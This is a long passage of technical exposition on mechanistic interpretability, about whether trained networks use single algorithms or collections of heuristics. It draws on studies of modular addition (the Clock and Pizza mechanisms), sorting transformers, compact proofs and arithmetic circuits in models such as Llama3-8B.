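Shared intermediate quantities are the most direct evidence of a single algorithm, and interchange interventions can test for them. Suppose a researcher runs the remainder network on a sum of 82 and copies in the output of the detector for 3 from a run on a sum of 60. The remainders become 0, 2 and 5, so the answer should change to 12. If it does, the detector works as the researcher thinks. However, someone who sees the network as only three separate rules adding points would also predict 12. To call the procedure unified, the researcher must also show that all three detectors work on every input.

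Researchers can measure reuse of parts without first proposing an algorithm, which makes it easier to test on a large model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested Gemma-2-2b, a small, older language model, on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had. For each kind, Sun scored every connection in the model by how much removing it changed performance, then checked whether different kinds of problem ranked the connections similarly. Requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families of problems. Problems with the longer number first were grouped separately from those with the longer number second. Accuracy on these mirror-image problems sometimes differed by more than 20%, which would be unexpected if the model had learned that order doesn't matter.

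The count of five families depends on the threshold, though. At 0.4 there was a single family, and as the threshold approached 1 every kind of problem became its own family. The data show that the model reuses its parts unevenly, but they don't determine how many procedures it has. Even perfect reuse would be weak evidence for an algorithm, since a lookup table spread across the whole network would also use the same parts for every input.

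Sun also argues that a network that learned a separate procedure for each input length would run out of room and fail beyond some length. The remainder method grows slowly by comparison. Detectors for 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are enough for all sums below 30,030, while a table for numbers up to 15,014 would need more than 225 million entries. But a trained network has a fixed size, so researchers can only see how its rules are spread over the inputs it already handles. They also have to decide what counts as one rule. The detector for 13 could count as one rule, as 13 rules for the possible remainders, or as 169 rules for the possible pairs of remainders.

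### Ablation and errors

Removing the detector for 7 from the original remainder network damages every sum. For 82, the answers 7, 22, 37, 52, 67, 82 and 97 now tie, and a random choice among them is right one time in seven. Every wrong answer is off by a multiple of 15, because the detectors for 3 and 5 still work. A researcher who saw only those errors could work out which remainders the network still had. In a typical bag of heuristics, removing one rule would harm only the answers for inputs it covers, and often not even those if other rules cover the same inputs.

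Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly while others fell to about zero, with almost none in between. The networks differed only in their starting weights. When the weights in both layers started at the same scale, 26% of the networks came to depend on the second layer. Increasing that layer's starting scale from 0.010 to 0.013 raised this share to 100%.

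This ablation clearly separates two solutions, but it doesn't show which is more general. Removing the *first* attention layer ruined every network, including those that later failed on longer lists, so widespread damage doesn't prove that a procedure is general. Damage limited to some inputs doesn't prove that a procedure is narrow, either. In most networks that depended on the second layer, removing it did no harm when the next number in order was exactly 1 higher. These networks divided the work between layers according to the gap between numbers, yet they were the ones that could sort longer lists.

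The networks that used only the first attention layer couldn't sort even short runs of consecutive numbers. Their measured accuracy was still perfect because such lists almost never came up in random tests. When a network makes no errors on ordinary inputs, researchers have to look for unusual inputs that make it fail, and it helps to have some idea of the mechanism first.

### Inputs beyond the training range

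The same weakness explains why networks using only the first layer were less accurate on longer lists, which contain more of the small gaps that these networks handle badly. If 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 128, the chance that a given number's successor is also on the list is about 12%. With 64 numbers it is about 50%, and with 128 it is certain. The networks that used both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

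Gatmiry and colleagues found the reverse pattern when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, which is a reason not to call the two-layer solution the real algorithm. Networks that used both layers did worse on long lists because they had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, and this happens more often as lists get longer. Success on longer inputs depends on which rare cases a solution handles badly and whether those cases become common, and the simplicity of the solution did not predict it.

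A network can fail beyond its training range for reasons other than relying on heuristics. Many transformers mark each token's place in the text with a position code, and the codes for later positions may never have appeared in training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) attributes failures on longer inputs to such limits and argues that these failures don't show that the network lacks the computation. Gatmiry and colleagues left position codes out of their networks for a similar reason.

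A network that implements an exact algorithm can also fail on inputs that require more layers than it has. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied whether transformers can tell which points in a graph (a set of points joined by links) are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem for all graphs whose connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. With two layers the limit is nine steps, and every such network fails on some graph with connected points ten steps apart.

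Ordinary two-layer transformers failed well before that. They were almost perfect on random graphs with 20 points, but got nearly every graph wrong when it consisted of two separate chains of ten points. Crossing such a chain takes only nine steps, so the number of layers was probably not the problem. In the simplified transformer, the weights split into two parallel parts. One follows links from point to point, while the other treats two points as connected if both have many links. Training on graphs beyond the limit strengthened the second part, because following links couldn't solve them. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, the networks learned to follow the links. Since a network can contain both an algorithm and heuristics, it is better to ask how much each contributes on which inputs than to ask which one the network uses.

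Correct answers on new inputs cannot prove that a network uses a single algorithm, because any finite set of answers fits many procedures that differ on other inputs. In 1967, E. M. Gold proved that examples of inputs and outputs cannot identify every computable function, a result that *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) applies to the training of neural networks. A test far outside the training range can rule out particular heuristics, but showing that the network uses a single algorithm also requires evidence from inside the network.

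### The heuristics hypothesis

Some people doubt that this distinction exists in neural networks. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that heuristics are a useful model of everything a neural network computes. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a rule that strengthens the signal for "dog" when the network has detected a dog's ears and snout. Each layer contains many such rules, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, networks generalize by combining rules in ways that did not occur in training. They may still search or plan, but they use heuristics to do it. The post adds, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

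This is a much looser idea of a "bag" than separate rules whose effects add up, because one rule can feed into another. The remainder network fits it, and so does ordinary addition with carrying, since each step of that procedure is a simple local rule. The post acknowledges that with an unlimited number of heuristics, one can break down practically any computation this way, so some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. But it also says the hypothesis predicts that people will be able to understand the breakdown, which researchers could test.

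That prediction doesn't follow from the rest. A logic gate is about as simple as a rule can be, but nobody can understand a computer program from a list of a billion gates. The hypothesis predicts little unless it restricts how rules combine. For example, it could say that each rule depends on only a few others, or that each rule covers a small part of the input range and the rules' effects only add up. The second version would predict that ablation causes local damage and that the network fails on inputs that no rule covers, so the remainder network would be a counterexample.

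The evidence is also biased in the hypothesis's favour because, according to the post, simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complex structures. A long list of known heuristics might therefore reflect the search methods as much as the networks.

### Most programs have no short description

There is a different argument against expecting to find a concise algorithm at all. Seiller calls an algorithm succinct if it is much smaller than the program that implements it. More precisely, its size must be at most f(n) for a program of size n, where f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. The share of programs with a succinct algorithm then also tends to zero.

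The proof is a counting argument. Take programs of 10,000 bits and let f be the square root, so that a succinct algorithm has at most 100 bits. There are 2^10,000 such programs but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less. If each description describes one program, the share of programs with a short description is below 2^101 / 2^10,000, or 1 in 2^9,899. Seiller concludes that "generic parameter configurations" of a neural network should not be expected to have succinct algorithms.

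Seiller ensures that each description stands for one program by assuming a fixed procedure that turns an algorithm into a program. This condition matters because, in practice, one algorithm has a great many implementations. For instance, swapping two neurons in the same layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the computation. Counting descriptions of exact weights is therefore a poor guide to how many networks follow some short procedure approximately, or with irrelevant details added.

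Training also appears to give a network's weights some structure, so they are not random draws from all possible weights. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimated the length of the shortest program that would produce a network's weights. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they rounded the weights, wrote them in binary and estimated the complexity of small blocks of digits from a table. The estimate fell as networks learned and rose when they began to overfit, fitting accidental details of the training data. But a short description of the weights need not explain how the network works. If a small program generates the training data, then that program, the training code and the random seed together form a short description of the network, but they don't explain how it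 adds.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They translated small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The direct translations were enormous, so they removed the parts that had little effect on the output and replaced others with simple standard operations. They accepted a program if it matched all of the model's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Networks that worked on longer inputs often yielded short, readable programs, such as one that counts brackets, so some trained networks do implement short algorithms, at least approximately. The method found no such program for networks that failed on longer inputs, but this is harder to interpret, because a short program might exist that uses operations outside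 the standard set.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

Researchers can also compare two networks without first writing down what either one does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. An interpretation is a high-level model at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations are all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is within a small distance of some implementation of the other.

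Researchers have to fix in advance how detailed an interpretation of a network should be. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level of detail, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because both can be described as a single step from input to answer. A network that adds by remainders and one that adds by carrying would then have the same interpretation.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score they call congruity. It works as follows:

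1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether two variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks. Similarity means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

If the two networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be the closer pair only about half the time, and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always the closer pair, congruity is 0. A high score doesn't distinguish a shared algorithm from a shared bag of heuristics, since two networks with the same heuristics would also score highly.

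Sun and Toneva tested the score on a task with known solutions, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures and made 100 networks for each. Four began by sorting the list, and the other two used counting and checks for duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups, so the score also reflected partial similarity between procedures that share a step.

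They then studied the indirect object task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, including Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium. Sun and Toneva suspect that similar name mover heads are responsible, but they have not confirmed this.

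## Modular addition in small networks: evidence from the weights

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Researchers usually replace the 12, called the modulus, with a prime number such as 59 or 113, and train a small network to add any two numbers below that prime.

Modular addition allows closer inspection than almost any other task. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. The networks often reach 100% accuracy, and they are small enough to study neuron by neuron. Even so, researchers have had to revise their account of these networks several times.

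### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs for modulus 113. They found that it treats numbers as angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times a goes round the circle as it increases from 0 to 113. The procedure has four steps:

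1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for the others.
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results to get each answer's logit.

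One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For modulus 59, the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers would score cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding frequencies widens the gap. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which a later study found together in one network, the right answer scores 3 and no other answer scores above 1.94.

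Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in its logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short trigonometric formula with one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss, the penalty that training minimises, by only 3%. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

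Some replacements improved the network. Keeping only the five frequencies in the logits cut the loss by 70%. The rest of the logits is therefore mostly noise for this task, though the network still computes it. The formula performs modular addition slightly better than the network does. Similarly, the indirect object circuit gave the right name in many sentences where GPT-2 small gave the wrong one.

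### How the procedure replaces memorisation

Networks trained on this task often show grokking. They soon get the training examples right but fail on other pairs, and much later they quite suddenly get those right too. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, this later improvement came after about 10,000 passes through the training data. If we look only at its answers, the network seems to have learned the procedure at that point.

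Knowing the final procedure let the researchers check. They defined two measures of progress:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the trigonometric procedure improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are missing. It stays low while the network can rely on memorised answers.

The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while performance on new pairs barely changed. The loss on new pairs dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network discarded its memorised answers.

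During the middle phase, the network contained both a lookup table and a general algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the memorised part as noise that hampers the algorithm. Someone who tested the network on new pairs after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though much of the algorithm was already in place.

Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, seems to cause the change, since the trigonometric procedure works with smaller weights than the memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok. Researchers cannot use the two measures to predict grokking, though, because the measures depend on frequencies that can be found only in the finished network.

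Later work explains part of how these networks develop during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies emerge in two-layer networks as a kind of lottery, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an early advantage. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a circle usually becomes visible in the last layer before the embeddings settle into their own circle.

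### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure above the Clock and found a second one. They worked with modulus 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could only add the two embeddings together. Step 2 of the Clock multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which is difficult without variable attention. The second network instead used a procedure they call the Pizza:

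1. It places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, either in the direction w(a + b)/2 or in the opposite direction.
3. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle. This gives w(a + b) in either case, because doubling turns a difference of 180 degrees into a full circle. The MLP needs only absolute values for this, which are easy to build from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
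4. It compares the result with the angle of each possible answer c.

The two procedures give almost the same score for one frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For modulus 59 and frequency 1, numbers that differ by 29 have a factor of |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.027. That frequency then gives almost no information about the answer, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

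Each frequency is weak for a different gap between a and b, so the formula predicts which inputs a network will find hard. The network that Zhong and colleagues studied used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If all three have equal strength, the formula gives these values:

| a − b | Factor for 17 | Factor for 3 | Factor for 44 | Right answer's lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
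| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The right answer still wins in every row, but for numbers that differ by 26, a little noise could change the result.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing everything from the embeddings except one circle. The Pizza network's accuracy was then 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. For each isolated circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

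The Pizza network also partly compensated for its weak spots by pairing each circle with a companion on which nearly opposite numbers became neighbours. For instance, if a and b differ by 29, doubling the frequency from 1 to 2 makes the gap 58, one step short of a full turn. Removing these companion circles from the finished network lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify many networks automatically. Gradient symmetry is high if small changes to either input's embedding affect the logits in the same way, and was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. Distance irrelevance is low if the logits depend on a − b, and was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network. As the researchers gradually replaced constant attention with ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched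 later, and one very wide network used the Pizza even with fully ordinary attention.

Both procedures assume circular embeddings, but most networks failed the study's strict test for them. 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The networks that failed still solved the task, some with embeddings along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of those networks for later work.

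### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran every input and confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, but this doesn't explain how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that it does so by approximating an integral.

Neurons that share a frequency differ in their phase φ, the angle to which they respond most strongly. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, each neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). It then contributes to the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. The exact area is

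∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the result would be exact. The network has 512 neurons for all its frequencies together, and the average error is 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. "Approximate" has an unusually precise meaning here, since the error comes from using a limited number of unevenly spaced rectangles.

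The account fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks that differed in their random starting weights and training pairs, 100 had the same main frequency at each neuron's input and output. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions.

Yip and colleagues also found something odd. Their network had constant attention and should have used the Pizza, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. The reason was a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice as high as the first. It adds a term proportional to

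−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite, −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the second term strengthens the right answer where the Pizza is weak. When a and b are equal, it is −1 and reduces the right answer's lead, which is already large. If the second term has 0.42 times the strength of the first, the combined factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72, whereas the Pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The logits then look much more like the Clock's, although the network never multiplies the two inputs.

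The doubled frequencies follow the same idea as the companion circles, but here they had a large effect. Zhong and colleagues suspected that weight decay had pruned the companions in their network. Yip and colleagues used much weaker weight decay, which may be why the doubled frequencies mattered more.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

If a Pizza network can produce Clock-like logits, the networks identified as Clocks may not be true Clocks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons of the two networks published by Zhong and colleagues by frequency and examined the inputs to their ReLUs. These inputs should place the pairs (a, b) on a circle in a true Clock, at positions that depend only on a + b, whereas in a Pizza the pairs should fill a disc, lying close to the centre when a and b are nearly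 opposite in phase. Both networks had a disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks. With ordinary or constant attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal, as expected in a Pizza. But a design that received the two embeddings side by side kept a and b separate, and its pairs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because the disc is a flattened version of the torus, they argue that all these networks use the same process, which maps a torus or a disc to a circle of answers.

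They conclude that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. The evidence supports this for the first layer, but differences remain. Their own tables show a "very strong" difference between networks with ordinary and constant attention on Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetry measure. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also have a weak component that depends on a + b directly, as in the Clock. The difference is probably one of degree, with attention doing a little of the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues attributed to it.

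*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats both procedures as cases of a more general one, the approximate Chinese remainder procedure. The invented network in the previous section found a sum from its exact remainders, but that method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime has none.

An approximate remainder can be understood through a neuron's frequency. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a neuron's response to a is cos(2π × 11a/66) = cos(2πa/6). This depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6, so 0, 6 and 12 all get the same response. With modulus 67, the same frequency gives 0 a response of 1, 6 a response of 0.996, and 60 a response of 0.59. Numbers a few steps of 6 apart still get almost the same response, but no longer exactly the same. The paper calls a set of such numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows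 the answer to one of these sets, and the right answer is where the sets for different frequencies overlap.

The procedure needs few frequencies. By the paper's theorem, five random frequencies are enough for at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than 0.5 when the modulus is 59. For a modulus 100 times as large, nine are enough for a lead of 0.9. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing neurons with simple waves left accuracy at 100% in a wide range of network designs, though later layers of transformers needed extra terms.

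The researchers started with a stricter hypothesis, that networks use exact remainders when the modulus has factors. Networks trained with modulus 66 did favour frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one and combined it with others that do not divide it. The looser description fits more networks because it does not specify how each neuron's response arises, though it also predicts less about any one network. The Pizza formula identifies the weak pairs for a given set of frequencies, whereas the general procedure does not.

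*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also learn a small number of frequencies. Addition may still be an unusually easy case. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known exact formula to look for, and it uses different progress measures for multiplication and addition.

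### Group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, and every member has one that undoes it. The shuffles of a small deck of cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle.

*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks use one procedure for all groups. Adding angles is the same as combining rotations, which matrices can represent. For other groups, the network would represent each member as a suitable matrix and multiply the matrices. The idea was attractive because it made Nanda and colleagues' procedure a special case of a general theory.

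*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) then examined networks that had learned to combine shuffles under the same training conditions and found a different procedure, based on cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all shuffles that leave a particular card on top. Sorting shuffles into cosets is more like finding remainders than multiplying matrices.

The two accounts were easy to confuse because any function on a finite group, including "which card is on top", can be written as a combination of matrix entries. Finding those entries in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the network multiplies the matrices. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later proposed an account meant to unify the earlier ones, built around a structure called a ρ-set circuit.

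### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A stricter test of an explanation could have caught some of these mistakes earlier. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. They tried this on one-layer transformers without an MLP that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy what they attend to.

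Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but this is impractical for larger networks. A compact proof instead uses a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, relying on the explanation to cover many inputs at once. The proof also includes a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still true but probably useless, for example "at least 0% accurate".

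Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof. These are averages over 151 networks:

| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division into an attention part and a copying part | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how those parts work inside | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding the errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

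The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out parts of the network. Mean ablation would set these parts to their average values, but a proof has to cover the values that do the most harm. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift a logit by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3. The proof has to allow for a total of 1.0 unless someone can show that the shifts cancel. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can grow quickly from one component to the next, until the guarantee is worthless even though the actual noise is small.

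The same problem affects the account of the MLP as an integral. Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3% to 5%, but without running every input they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70%. They know that gaps and overlaps between the rectangles partly cancel, but have no computationally efficient way to calculate by how much. A weak guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right and the remainder is harmless but nobody can yet prove it.

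Compact proofs still have an advantage over most tests because, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. An explanation that merely lists the network's behaviour on every input does not count as simple. Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to check their account of group multiplication.

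### Networks with a few hundred weights

Nanda and colleagues' network has over 200,000 weights, but its regularity makes it easier to explain than some far smaller networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They also put a lot of work into one with 432 weights but could not fully explain it.

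*AlgZoo* counts the work on modular addition and group operations among earlier attempts at full understanding, but concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding these networks. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes a practical version of this deliberately high standard. Using only the weights and no sample inputs, a researcher should be able to estimate a network's loss at least as accurately as someone who uses the same amount of computation to run it on random inputs. The estimate does not have to be a guarantee, so it can assume that small errors cancel, whereas a compact proof has to assume the worst case.

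## Arithmetic and bracket matching in pretrained language models: evidence from circuits

If a network is trained only on modular addition, researchers can test it on every input. Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and they use the same weights for everything else they do. Researchers have still found circuits for simple sums in several language models, but their descriptions of these circuits sound incompatible. In one description the circuit is a bag of heuristics, in another it adds up waves, and in a third it uses a version of the Clock procedure.

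These findings concern answers that a model gives without written working or a calculator, nearly always in a single step. Almost all of the findings come from specific open models released between 2019 and 2024. They do not establish limits on current systems, which are far more capable and can also write out their working or run a program.

### A circuit for 226 − 68

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied the models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =", with the four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300. Each number, including the answer, was a single token, so the models never received separate digits and had to produce the whole answer in one step.

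To find the circuit in Llama3-8B, they ran prompts like this one while patching in activations from another, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if the patch raised the probability of 38 and lowered that of 158. The important components work in three stages:

1. At the position of each number, the first layer's MLP adds information about that number, such as whether it ends in 8 or is greater than 100.
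2. A few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the final position, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there.

Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

To compute this score, Nikankin and colleagues divided the right answer's logit on each prompt by the highest logit of any token, which gives 1 whenever the model is right, and then normalised the result in the usual way. A high score therefore doesn't imply high accuracy. If the ratio were 0.5 with everything ablated and 0.98 on every prompt with only the circuit left, the faithfulness would be 0.96, but some wrong token would always have a slightly higher logit, so the circuit would never give the right answer. That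 is an extreme case, and nothing suggests it happened here. The circuit also kept every MLP whole, so its score is no evidence of how the MLPs compute.

### Sorting neurons into heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons. In each of the later layers, the 200 most important neurons, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness when the rest were held at their average values. The top neurons for two different operations had an average overlap of 54%, measured as intersection over union, which works out to about 70% of each set.

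They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. To see which answers a neuron promotes, they used the logit lens, a method that converts a component's output directly into scores for tokens. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It therefore slightly raises the score of 158 when the prompt is 226 − 68, as do other neurons that respond to different properties of the same prompt. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even, and these often pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers.

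Most of the patterns are of these kinds:

- A number or the result lies in a certain range.
- A number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- A number or the result has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- The two numbers are equal.

A program matched neurons to heuristics. For a heuristic that covers 1,000 prompts, for example, it found the 1,000 prompts on which a neuron contributes most and counted how many of them the heuristic also covers. The neuron matched the heuristic if the overlap was at least 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

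The researchers ran two ablation experiments to test whether the heuristics matter. In the first, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and for most heuristics it fell less on other prompts. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons miss prompts they should respond to and because several other heuristics support each answer. In the second experiment, they removed neurons, for each prompt, from all the heuristics that fit it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't fit.

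The results show that the neurons affect the answers to the prompts their labels predict, but not that the neurons form a bag of heuristics. A network that follows one procedure on every input could produce ablation results like those for Llama3-8B. For example, in the invented network that adds by remainders, the detector for 7 could consist of seven neurons, one for each remainder. Dividing 47 + 35 = 82 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, so removing the neuron for 5 would damage the answer and removing the neuron for 3 would not.

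### The 60% threshold and the missing errors

The 0.6 overlap threshold behind the 91% figure is stricter for narrow heuristics than for broad ones. "The first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron that responded at random would have an overlap of about 50%. For a heuristic that covers 4% of prompts, random overlap would be about 4%. The program also tries many heuristics on each neuron, which gives it more chances to find a match. Nikankin and colleagues had no known correct labels to compare with, so they chose the threshold by estimating wrong and missed matches by hand.

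A label can also be right without being the best description. One of the paper's example neurons has the label "the result is a multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most strongly, among them 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16.

The choice of prompts matters even more for the weaker models. To reduce noise, Nikankin and colleagues searched for circuits and ran their ablations only on prompts that the model had answered correctly. This excludes little for Llama3-8B, which is right on 95% of prompts, but GPT-J is right on only 37% and Pythia-6.9B on 43%, with 4% on subtraction. For these two models, an account of the correct answers covers less than half of what the model does. It may not explain the mistakes, since the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small fitted the correct answers almost perfectly but reproduced few of the mistakes.

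The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrect prompts had more matching neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' first suspicion that too few heuristics covered them, as one would expect if the bag of heuristics had gaps. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly higher on the correct prompts. This difference is weak support for the bag of heuristics, because it would be expected under any account in which these neurons write the answer.

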